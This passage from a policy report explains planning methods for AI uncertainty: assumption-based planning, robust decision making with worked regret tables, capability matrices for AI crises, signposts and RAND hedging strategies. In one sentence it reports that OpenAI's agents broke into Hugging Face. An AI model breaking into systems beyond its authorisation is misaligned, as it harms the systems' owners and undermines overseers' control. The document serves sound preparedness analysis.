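His argument also concerns predictions years or decades ahead, so it is not a reason for planners to ignore short-term forecasts. Some forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead quite closely.

### Assumption-based planning

Most ministries already have a plan and need to know what could ruin it. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990 to answer that question. For example, a ministry that wants to protect its electricity grid until 2031 might have chosen to watch the few companies and countries that build the strongest AI.

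1. List the assumptions the plan depends on. One technique is to search the text for "will" and "must", which often mark claims that nobody has defended. Here it would turn up the assumption that the scenario grid exposed, that the strongest AI will stay with a few developers.
2. Pick out the assumptions that could fail before 2031. This one could, because developers can publish their models and thieves can steal them.
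3. Choose signposts, which are observable events agreed in advance as signs that an assumption is failing and that the plan needs review. The ministry might choose the day when a freely downloadable model matches, on a hacking test, the best private model of a year earlier.
4. Plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. The ministry could help developers guard their models against theft.
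5. Plan hedging actions, which limit the damage if the assumption fails anyway. Engineers could practise running the grid by hand.

A small team can do all this without a computer model or probability estimates. The method suits the continuity assumption well because that assumption does the most harm when it is unwritten. But someone has to notice the assumption first. People shown a fault tree with branches removed rarely noticed that they were missing, and a team whose members all share an assumption may overlook it. The method also examines one plan at a time, so it cannot show whether a different plan would be better. Controlled tests of whether it improves decisions are hard to find.

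### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out a way to compare plans in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their method, robust decision making, is designed for deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how causes lead to effects. Analysts who use it look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is the best in none, rather than the plan that best suits the most likely future.

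1. Officials and analysts list the available plans, the goals and the uncertain factors. They build a computer model that estimates how each plan would perform in a given future.
2. The computer runs every plan through a very large number of futures. Nine uncertain factors with three possible values each produce 19,683.
3. For each run it calculates the plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does in that future than the best available plan for that future.
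4. Analysts look for what the high-regret futures have in common. Watching developers might turn out to fail whenever strong models spread and the grid's equipment is old, whatever happens to export controls.
5. They add a hedge or a signpost for those futures and run the model again.
6. Officials decide whether to pay to remove the weaknesses that remain. Only now do they ask how likely the bad futures are.

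The RAND group, which Danzig quotes, valued scenario exercises but thought that any small set of scenarios was "ultimately arbitrary" and that the way analysts sorted scenarios could bias the result. So the group used many futures, preferring to include some implausible ones rather than leave out a plausible one.

The method depends heavily on the model. Water planners on the Colorado River have used it with models of rainfall and river flow that scientists have tested against decades of measurements, but no such record exists for AI crises. If the people who build a model never think of AI agents cooperating with one another, none of the 19,683 futures will include it. Counting futures can also mislead, because the runs, like the boxes of a scenario grid, are not equally likely.

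In 2017, Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues published an experiment in which participants recommended a policy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose policies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. The presentation clearly changed people's choices, but whether it improved them depends on how likely those worst futures were. Lempert had also helped to invent robust decision making.

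### Three plans and their regrets

This example uses invented figures to illustrate regret. A government has three plans for AI. The table gives each plan's total cost in billions of dollars, including any damage, if AI changes the world slowly, steadily or abruptly.

| Plan | Slow | Steady | Abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expect continuity | 10 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| B: prepare fully now | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
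| C: prepare in stages, with signposts | 20 | 35 | 90 | 30 |

If change is abrupt, B is the best plan at 60, so A's regret is 140 and C's is 30. If change is slow, A is best at 10, so B's regret is 40 and C's is 10. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret chooses C.

If planners never think of abrupt change, or strike it off the list as unrealistic, the largest regrets become 5 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C, and the same rule selects A. Omitting that one future changes the choice, and an official could not tell from the shorter table that it was missing.

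The choice also depends on which plans are listed. Suppose a contractor proposes Plan D, a crash programme that costs 100 in slow or steady change but only 20 in abrupt change. Its largest regret is 90, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost of abrupt change from 60 to 20, which raises C's largest regret to 70 and leaves B's at 40, so the government now picks B because of a plan it has rejected. An official who uses regret should therefore check that the government could really carry out every plan on the list.

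The rule also ignores probability, which is its attraction when nobody trusts the probabilities and its weakness when somebody knows something useful about them. Suppose steady change has a 30 percent chance and abrupt change has a chance of *p*, which leaves slow change with 0.7 − *p*. The average costs are:

- Plan A: 19 + 190*p*
- Plan B: 50 + 10*p*
- Plan C: 24.5 + 70*p*

Plan A is cheapest on average if the chance of abrupt change is below about 4.6 percent (5.5/120), Plan C is cheapest between 4.6 and 42.5 percent, and Plan B is cheapest above that. Two analysts who put the chance at 10 and 35 percent don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should choose C. If they put it at 2 and 10 percent, they should choose different plans, and better forecasts would be worth paying for. Placing the probability in one of these three broad ranges is much easier than predicting the year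 AGI will arrive.

In the slow future, the robust plan, C, still costs twice as much as A, and the government gets little for the extra $10 billion. Sarma and colleagues add drawbacks that are harder to measure, such as rules that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford to follow, or useful research that nobody attempts. A critic who expects slow change can reasonably want to see these in the table before accepting C as the prudent choice.

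### Deriving capabilities from many AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues plan around capabilities rather than a list of likely emergencies. They apply the principles of robust decision making, but use people's ratings instead of a computer model.

1. They take four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber emergencies that involve AI. In each class they ask three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For cyber emergencies, the questions are whether somebody intended the harm, whether the capability is in few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval.
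2. They describe each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power. The full list has 65.
3. For each scenario, raters ask whether it creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
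4. A government then applies a rule that reflects its priorities. A cautious one might want capabilities that help in the most scenarios without severe side effects. Another might count only those that could change the course of a crisis.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that held for the full list, a government could start on both before its officials had agreed about risk. But under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 percent. The raters judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, and none of the 12 had a substitute.

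Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves, and no rating had more than two raters. Their paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The more useful result so far is that a small team could build such a matrix. Their recommendation that is easiest to carry out is to name a lead institution for each class of crisis before one happens, and it hardly depends on the numbers.

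Planning without probabilities still depends on which futures someone chooses to consider. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of these involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards it. Mengesha and colleagues' own three-question grids make such a bias easier to see but do not remove it. Where several scenarios fitted one combination of answers, they kept a more severe one. They found that every scenario could occur in at least two of the five futures that GO-Science describes for 2030, but only 14 percent fitted "Slow Burn", the most cautious. The capabilities are therefore robust mainly across futures in which AI advances quickly.

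Their "no-regret" rule also differs from regret in the table of three plans. It excludes capabilities with severe side effects on other people, but it can still allow an expensive capability that helps only a little. A finance ministry would have to add prices before comparing the capabilities with each other or with other spending, such as a hospital.

### Have AI systems passed the signposts?

How well Plan C works depends on its signposts. Sarma and colleagues offer two: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would require planners to revise plans that assume AGI is far off. Evidence published by early October 2026 did not clearly show that AI had reached either signpost, but simple extrapolation suggested it could reach both around the end of the year.

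METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR does not trust its measurements beyond that point. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times as long, so the best-known public test cannot show whether a system has reached the signpost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. At that rate, if a system could complete 16-hour tasks in March 2026, its successor could complete 80-hour tasks around the turn of the year, though still with only a 50% success rate.

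OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems, under human direction, could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Since the systems often needed help with tasks that fit within a working day, they were not completing multiweek projects alone.

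The signpost on research is harder to judge because the answer depends on what one counts. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If that share grew linearly, it would reach 50 percent around February 2027. If it kept doubling at the same rate, it would have reached 50 percent by about the end of September 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, under human supervision. Measured by the code the company merged, the signpost is long past, because Claude wrote over 80 percent of that code in May.

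Writing most of the code is different from doing most of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A ministry that adopts this signpost should decide beforehand whether the signpost refers to code, tasks or accepted findings, and whether one company's research is enough, so that officials aren't arguing about the definition when they should be reviewing the plan.

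Sarma and colleagues also list five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing, and capabilities that matter for security. They warned that annual assessments might be too slow, and some of their own descriptions of AI were out of date within months. Early in 2026 they wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in security-related fields, but that July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also placed AI well below experts on FrontierMath. In September the technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

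The paper gives mixed advice on what should happen when AI passes a signpost. Its summary calls for explicit triggers, but a later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. It points out that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable. The two positions are compatible if a signpost requires officials to hold a review but leaves the response open. The risk is that the review becomes a formality, so it would help to specify in advance who must attend, the deadline, and which decisions they must confirm or change.

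Different policies also need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on a system's capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for changes in wages and employment, although governments need years to pass the laws and set up the programmes. Sarma and colleagues think support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

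### Two ways to hedge

Two 2026 RAND papers propose hedges against an unpredictable future. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about a race in which the United States and its rivals all believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, gave each superpower less reason to attack in a hurry. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

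In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more concerned with accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms already using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Jackson expects many incidents that fall well short of catastrophe but together offset much of the economic gain from AI. He concludes that a country should aim for the largest net benefit over time, which the first to build advanced AI will not necessarily achieve.

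A country that starts late could still win on Jackson's terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents, for a net gain of $60 billion. A second country starts two years later, gains $90 billion a year and loses $15 billion, for a net gain of $75 billion. The second country's cumulative net gain matches the first's ten years after the first country started, and is larger from then on.

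| | AGI Rideout | Jackson's resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | War or coercion during a race to AGI | Frequent accidents, misuse and disruption |
| Who acts | Mainly the national government | Everyone from individuals and firms to national governments |
| Aim | Avoid disaster and keep options open | Keep more of AI's benefits |
| Where it could fail | A rival gains an advantage too large to withstand | The leader's advantage lets it stop others from catching up |

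Both hedges would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2045, and a power grid that can recover quickly would serve either purpose. Both would be less useful if the first country to reach AGI really could disable its rivals within days, because the late starter in the example would never get its ten years. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures address that danger more directly than Jackson's proposals, but could alarm a rival that cannot tell whether a weapon is meant for defence or attack.

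Jackson's four scenarios all assume that advanced AI brings large benefits and vary only the costs, so they do not test how useful his advice would be if AI progress were slow and disappointing. Much of it would still have some value, because backups and trained repair crews also help after a storm. Countermeasures against AI-enabled forces would be harder to put to another use if those forces never appeared.

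### When a signpost comes too late

A signpost helps only if the government has time to respond after seeing it. Suppose a ministry waits three months for new test results, takes three months to decide, and needs a year to recruit experts and set them to work. It will be ready 18 months after the event it was watching for. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. To be ready when AI can do 80-hour projects, the ministry would have to set its signpost at tasks of about three and a half hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, almost exactly that length.

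Delay can also change which plan is best. Plan C costs 90 in abrupt change because its signposts give enough warning for some preparation. If the warning comes late and the cost rises above 100, C's largest regret exceeds 40 and B becomes the best plan. A government that cannot act quickly on a warning has a stronger reason to prepare in full now, even if it does not think abrupt change has become more likely.

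Abrupt change might also come without a signpost. A company could make a large advance in private, or a new training method could work the first time somebody tries it at scale. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations in the RAND report would not be ready if AGI arrives within four years, as some company leaders expect. They recommend beginning at once with whatever officials can do quickly. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave open when a government should invest in each capability, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

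Setting the signposts earlier gives more time but causes more false alarms, and Kent's worry that readers tire of these applies here too. It is usually better to make the response faster. Following Danzig's advice to decide some things faster and others later, the ministry would hire its experts, write the emergency powers and agree terms with AI companies now, because these steps take longest and are useful in most futures. It would wait to buy any particular defensive system until it knew more about the attacks, but would have the money and authority to buy one within weeks.
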